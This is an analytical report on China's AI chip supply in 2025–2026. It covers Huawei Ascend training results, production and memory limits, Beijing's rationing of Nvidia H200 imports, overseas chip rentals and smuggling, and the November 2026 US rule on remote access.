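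It is unclear whether the 50% increase applies only to a company's first project on Ascend or to every later one too, which makes a big difference to the long-run cost. It is also unclear how much of the increase comes from slower chips rather than software. The engineers cost little compared with the hardware, since 50,000 Ascend chips would cost about $1 billion at the $20,000 each that Epoch AI assumes for the 950DT. The delay probably hurts a developer more than the cost of engineers does, because losing half a year may mean releasing its model after its rivals have moved on.

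### Has anyone trained a leading model on Chinese chips?

Until recently, few Chinese developers tried to replace Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones. Of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, over 90% were trained on Western chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

The best-known attempt to train a model on Chinese chips failed. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing unnamed people, that DeepSeek had tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but never completed a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply* reports that the authorities had persuaded DeepSeek to try, and that it ran into unstable performance and slow links between chips.

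Huawei had already published evidence that its Ascend chips could train large models. In April 2025 it reported training Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend chips at a utilisation of over 50%. Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed used for arithmetic that training strictly requires. A month later Huawei reported 30% for Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 chips. For comparison, Meta reported 38% to 43% when it trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100s.

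The drop from 50% to 30% has a lot to do with the second model's design. Pangu Ultra MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network, so the chips have to exchange far more data. DeepSeek's models use the same approach, but Huawei had its own chip engineers and could choose a model design that suited Ascend, whereas DeepSeek had built its software around CUDA. The Pangu papers and the R2 report are therefore compatible, even though Huawei succeeded with Ascend in 2025 and DeepSeek, one of its most capable customers, did not.

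The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute has since narrowed that gap. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes the institute's further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910C chips. The open-source recipe it started from achieved only 11.67% utilisation. Communication took up 52% of the chips' working time, and the kernels for sparse attention, DeepSeek's method of reading only selected parts of a long text, left the arithmetic units mostly idle while moving data. The institute rearranged the work and rewrote kernels, raising utilisation to 34.22% and each chip's useful operations per second from about 90 trillion to about 270 trillion.

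The tripling shows that a customer can lose much of Ascend's speed by running standard software on it, and that skilled engineers can recover that speed without new hardware. But the institute was adapting a finished model to solve planning and scheduling problems. Training a model from scratch takes far more computing and requires a cluster to stay stable for much longer.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, announced that it had developed its LongCat-2.0 model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. This is the strongest evidence that a company can train a very large model without Nvidia. But without a utilisation figure, it is hard to tell how many Nvidia chips would have done the same job.

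#### Which chips DeepSeek used for V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the model DeepSeek released in April 2026, describes a test of one technique on both Nvidia's chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. The technique overlaps computing with communication, and DeepSeek measured a speed-up of 1.5 to 1.73 times for ordinary inference. The version it published runs on Nvidia's CUDA software. For the main training run, the report gives the amount of data and the learning rates but doesn't identify the chips. Many people took V4's release as proof that DeepSeek had moved to Huawei, but the report doesn't establish that.

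DeepSeek wrote at least some of its training code for Nvidia hardware. To make training reproducible, DeepSeek says, it gave a separate memory buffer to each "SM", Nvidia's term for the processing units inside its chips. It did this for the backward pass, the step that works out how to adjust the parameters and that happens only in training. Quartz (2026) reported that Huawei said its processors had played a role in V4's training, but that the split between the two companies' chips was unknown.

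The evidence on inference is clearer. TrendForce reported that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips could run DeepSeek's V4 on the day of its release, whereas support on chips other than Nvidia's had typically lagged by months. Geo News (2026) reported that DeepSeek attributed V4-Pro's high price and limited availability to "constraints in high-end compute capacity" and expected the price to fall sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems arrived in large numbers in the second half of the year.

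In August DeepSeek instead raised the price of V4-Pro's output from 6 yuan per million tokens to 27 yuan at peak hours and 13.5 yuan at other times, according to Caixin Global's *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro and raises API prices by as much as 1,100%* (2026). The peak price was slightly above the $3.48 launch price that Fortune (2026) reported. Either strong demand or a shortage of chips could explain the rise, but Huawei's new supply had evidently not made V4-Pro cheap by then.

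### Can Huawei make enough chips?

US and allied export controls keep the most advanced manufacturing equipment out of China. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Huawei could compensate with larger dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. For the Ascend 950, Huawei instead cut each of the chip's two logic dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably to get more working dies from each wafer. As a result, the 950 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 8,000, down from about 12,500 for its predecessor, the 910C. McGuire reads this decline as a sign that Huawei was struggling to make powerful chips without TSMC.

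High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is an even tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that China's own memory makers will supply enough for only about 240,000 Ascend chips in 2026. Another 750,000 chips, half of Huawei's output, will be the 950PR, which uses slower memory that is easier to obtain. Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM will probably run out this year. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 in 2028, but other Chinese chip designers will want a share.

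In December 2025, McGuire forecast Huawei's output under two sets of assumptions. In the median case, Huawei would make 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. The aggressive case doubled each figure. McGuire assumed that Nvidia would make 4.5 million chips in 2025 and increase its output by 50% each year. The total computing power of Huawei's chips would then fall from under 3% of Nvidia's to 1% by 2027 in the median case, and from 5% to 2% in the aggressive case.

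Huawei has made more chips than McGuire's median forecast. Epoch AI puts its 2025 output at 800,000, the same as McGuire's aggressive forecast. At the rate IDC counted for the first half of 2026, Huawei would pass 1 million for the year, and Epoch AI expects 1.5 million. Yet McGuire was about right on the gap in computing power, because Nvidia's chips are so much faster that Huawei's amount to less than 4% of Nvidia's total in 2026.

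Others are more optimistic about Huawei. According to McGuire, the Trump administration approved H200 sales partly because it feared that Huawei was becoming a viable competitor. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told the Associated Press that Huawei had produced its latest upgrade far more quickly than before. Bernstein has projected that China's supply of AI chips will exceed its demand by 2028.

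Bernstein's forecast is more useful for China than the comparison with Nvidia's worldwide output, because Chinese companies need enough chips for their own work, and they could have enough even if Huawei made a small fraction of what Nvidia makes. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, at least 13 times its output this year, under optimistic assumptions about China's memory industry. But China's demand is growing too, and Peddie reports that Huawei acknowledged in September that it could not make enough chips to meet it.

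### What domestic chips can take over now

Chinese chips are good enough for most inference, and the main problem is getting hold of them. Companies have run DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 on Huawei and Alibaba hardware, according to a South China Morning Post article summarised by Observatorio Global UDLAP. DeepSeek's engineers reportedly found that Huawei's 910C reached 60% of the inference performance of Nvidia's H100, so an operator can make up the difference by using more chips.

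The shortage is worst for decode, the stage of inference that generates the answer and needs fast memory. The 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes per second, so it could read a 70-gigabyte model about 23 times a second, compared with 57 for Nvidia's H20. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage that processes the prompt, where memory speed matters less. A company that uses 950PRs therefore still needs other chips for decode.

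Developers need those other chips for training. Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend chips with HBM that Huawei makes in 2026 will have the combined processing performance of about 500,000 H100s. McGuire put xAI's Colossus, the largest data centre operating in late 2025, at the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, which have the same processing performance as H100s. Huawei's whole supply for the year would therefore fill fewer than two such data centres, even if none of the chips were set aside for decode. A company with enough chips and engineers can train a very large model on domestic hardware, as Meituan did, but China's leading developers could not all do so at once.

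## Whether a mix of Nvidia and domestic chips is the better course

Chinese chips can handle most inference, but they are too scarce for every leading developer to train on. One compromise is to train on Nvidia's chips for now and reserve the inference market for Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Revenue from those sales would fund better chips, and demand would be steady because a model needs inference for as long as it has users.

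The drawback is that developers who train on Nvidia's chips write for CUDA first. They may have to redo the work of moving to Ascend whenever they change a model's design. Huawei also gets less practice with long training runs, where its customers have had the most trouble.

The compromise also depends on how many Nvidia chips Beijing lets in. In 2026 it let in very few.

### How Beijing rationed the H200

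An H200 reaches a Chinese data centre only after Washington licenses the sale, a company orders the chip, Beijing approves the import and Nvidia delivers it. The reported quantities fall sharply between licensing and delivery.

A US rule published in January in the Federal Register (2026) limits Nvidia's H200 shipments to China and Macau to half the number it ships to customers in the United States, and requires buyers to prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says Washington approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The chips travel from Taiwan through the United States, which charges a 25% tariff on them.

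Reuters reported in mid-January that Chinese customs officials had told agents that Nvidia's H200s were not permitted to enter the country. About two weeks later, it reported that Beijing had conditionally approved purchases by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, but officials were still working out the conditions and few chips had shipped.

In July The Information reported a fuller plan, which Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026) summarises. The largest AI companies could import fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, less than half of what they had requested, and could use them only for training on public data. A week later Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200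 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) adds that the remark covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

The first sizeable deliveries came in August. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026). The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) reviewed each order separately.

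| Step | Who decides | Reported quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for 2026, placed by December 2025 | Chinese companies | more than 2 million |
| US licences | BIS | up to 100,000 each for selected companies |
| Conditional approvals, January | Beijing | more than 400,000 |
| Planned import limit, July | Beijing | fewer than 200,000 |
| Mainland deliveries, by early November | Nvidia, after NDRC review | about 10,000 each to several companies |

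Trivium China, a research firm, calls the July plan a "just enough" policy. Domestic chipmakers would keep the inference market, and Chinese developers could still train models, though with far less computing power than American rivals. The limit on data reflects Beijing's security worries. It would hardly affect the early stage of training, which relies mostly on public text, but it would stop companies from using the chips to train on customers' conversations or purchases.

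Beijing told companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Hong Kong lies outside the mainland's customs border, so engineers in Shenzhen can use chips there over a network without anyone importing them. But Hong Kong's data centres have only about 581 megawatts of capacity. Reuters reported that around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by early November. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw 420 megawatts, nearly three-quarters of that capacity.

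### What the four big buyers use

Baidu and Alibaba have gone furthest in developing their own chips. Baidu announced in April 2025 that it had a cluster of 30,000 of its Kunlun chips that could train models like DeepSeek's. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, sold more chips than Cambricon in the first half of 2026. Both companies can move work to their own hardware when foreign supply fails, although Alibaba still planned to spend heavily on Nvidia's chips abroad.

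ByteDance is designing a chip too, and buys from Huawei and Cambricon in the meantime, according to CFi.CN's *美出口限制升级 腾讯阿里字节AI预算大转向国产芯片* (2026). Tencent relies more on outside suppliers. Its largest domestic supplier is Huawei, and it also backs Enflame, a Shanghai chip designer.

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu have a commercial reason not to depend on Huawei, whose cloud business competes with theirs. A cloud company that orders Huawei's Ascend chips shows a rival how much capacity it is about to add. When chips are scarce, Huawei also decides whose order to fill first. An Alibaba executive could therefore support self-reliance and still prefer Nvidia, which is less of a direct rival in the Chinese cloud market.

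### The smaller chipmakers

Buyers who want a Chinese chip but not Huawei's can choose from several companies. Cambricon, which grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sells specialised AI chips. Moore Threads, founded by a former head of Nvidia's China business, makes graphics cards as well as AI chips. MetaX, founded by former AMD employees, sells general-purpose AI processors, as does Biren. Hygon makes AI accelerators, as well as server processors based on a design it licensed from AMD.

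Cambricon gained most visibly from the restrictions. Its revenue in the first half of 2025 was 2.88 billion yuan, about 44 times as much as a year earlier, and it made a profit of about 1 billion yuan after years of losses. Hygon, a larger and more established business, grew 45% over the same period.

The other companies gained mainly from investors. Moore Threads raised 8 billion yuan in Shanghai in December 2025, and its shares rose more than 400% on their first day. MetaX raised about 4.2 billion yuan there the same month, and its shares rose almost 700%. Biren raised HK$5.6 billion in Hong Kong in January 2026. Together they raised about $2.4 billion, about as much as Nvidia earned from its licensed China sales in a single quarter of 2026.

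Moore Threads said in its prospectus that US curbs on advanced chips were speeding up Chinese customers' switch to domestic ones. The company had reason to stress this because it was selling shares, but the restrictions also hurt chipmakers like it. In 2023, the US put Moore Threads and Biren on its trade blacklist, which cut them off from leading foreign foundries. They now compete with Huawei for Chinese manufacturing capacity and memory, so adding chip designers does not necessarily increase China's chip supply.

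### Does protection speed up domestic chips?

Older American controls on Nvidia's stronger chips, and customers' fear of further controls, probably explain more of Cambricon's growth than Beijing's guidance to favor domestic chips does. Cambricon's revenue in the first quarter of 2025 was already more than 40 times that of a year earlier, before Washington restricted the H20 and before Beijing began its campaign against the chip.

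Huawei already has more demand than it can meet, so keeping H200s out of China does not increase its sales for now and leaves Chinese developers with fewer chips for training. The H200s stored in Hong Kong had more combined processing performance than all the Ascend chips with high-bandwidth memory that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

AI companies bear the expense and delay of moving to Ascend. China may benefit later from stronger chipmakers, but ByteDance and DeepSeek have to compete with American developers now.

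A better argument for protection concerns the end of the decade. Factories for chips and memory take years to build, and investors will pay for them only if they expect customers when the factories open. If Beijing let in every H200 today, investors might doubt that it would protect the market in 2028, by which time Bernstein expects a surplus of chips.

Beijing could reassure investors and still let in more training chips. It could promise domestic suppliers the inference market for several years and allow H200 imports for training until Huawei can fill its orders. The July plan had roughly this design. Imports at the plan's full limit would have added processing performance equal to up to 40% of that of Huawei's Ascend chips with high-bandwidth memory in 2026. The 20,000 chips that arrived in August added only 4%.

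### Renting abroad

Chinese developers made up for part of the shortage by renting chips abroad. A data centre operator in Malaysia or Japan buys and runs the chips, and the Chinese customer sends in its data and takes away the finished model. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with 60 hard drives of training data. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tencent was using most of the roughly 15,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, a generation newer than the H200, at a company with a data centre in Osaka.

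This was legal because American export rules covered the chips but not their remote use. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the law firm Wiley traces the exemption to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that its rules didn't cover providing computing power through the cloud. Renting also suited Beijing in one respect, because the chips never entered the mainland and didn't count against the ration.

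Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported in August that a US agency was mapping China's remote rentals of Nvidia chips after Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, drew attention to them. By November, Nvidia was also limiting these rentals by requiring its cloud partners to meet a 51% quota for non-Chinese business, according to Downing (2026) in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

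### How many chips are smuggled

Some restricted chips also reach China illegally, usually through companies in third countries that resell them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

The newest estimate is much higher: in *No Red Flags*, an article for SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would be about 745,000 chips if each drew as much power as those in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks. The estimate may cover several years, so it does not show that smuggling grew fivefold after 2024.

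Trade statistics provide part of the evidence. Servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far more than ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. Some of it must be ordinary servers, which fall under the same customs code, but the figures also leave out chips that reached China by other routes. China also reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. That gap is weaker evidence and proves little on its own, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped.

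Smuggled chips are a poor basis for national policy. They come without reliable support, and Downing reports that black-market prices for systems with Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million.

### The November rule

On November 16, 2026, BIS released a rule to close the rental route, and it took effect three days later. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule followed allegations, recounted in *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security* (Tatlow, 2026), that Chinese intelligence had targeted Huang through a businesswoman whose Singapore company bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

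Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million of "aggregate TPP". The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and companies based in Macau and other places under an American arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual TPPs, so for H200s, at 15,832 each, the threshold works out as:

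12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s

For the chips in Nvidia's GB200 racks, the limit is about 300, or just over four racks. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, each with the same total processing performance as an H200. Even that fairly small cluster would be 2.7 times the limit for chips with that performance. Tencent's reported use of chips in Japan would be dozens of times the limit.

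Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies across data centres that are networked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a cluster between buildings. The rule also applies if an operator buys chips for other customers and later rents them to Chinese ones. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence.

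The rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt from the limits on remote access, which should help ByteDance keep TikTok's feed running on rented chips.

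Chinese developers may respond by training at home and running finished models abroad, according to SemiAnalysis, as summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would make sense under the threshold, because a company can serve users from many separate sites with 700 H200s each but can't easily train a large model that way. This arrangement would also reverse the division of labour that Beijing wanted, since developers would have to train on whatever chips they had in China and could use Nvidia's abroad for inference.

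The rule still has gaps. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. But the rule has had quick effects. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled, and Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

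### Nvidia's halt and the 2027 budgets

The day after BIS released the rule, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter ended October 25 but planned no further shipments. She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. At about $27,000 per H200, the price Reuters had reported, those sales would amount to roughly 90,000 chips. That is more than the known mainland deliveries, so the total may include chips that went to Hong Kong.

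Nvidia reinstated Huang as chief executive on November 23, but by early December there was no public sign that shipments had resumed. Meanwhile, the blacklisting of Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary had made it harder for Alibaba to expand abroad.

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic suppliers, according to four people quoted in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), another Reuters report. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips, as The News International's *China’s tech giants rewrite AI chip strategy as US restrictions mount* (2026) also reported. Tencent is considering moving half of that, and would move nearly all of it if it could get no Nvidia chips. Alibaba had planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia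 chips overseas. All three companies are waiting to see how Washington applies the rule before they settle on a final amount.

Domestic suppliers will struggle to make enough chips to meet this spending. Half of Tencent's budget would buy about 105,000 Ascend chips at $20,000 each, and China's memory makers could supply enough high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 Ascend chips in 2026. The November rule also restricts Chinese designers' access to advanced manufacturing at TSMC and Samsung, which could delay the chips ByteDance and others are designing for themselves. CFi.CN reports that Tencent's total capital spending may fall in 2027 and that Alibaba may lower its long-term target for data centre capacity.
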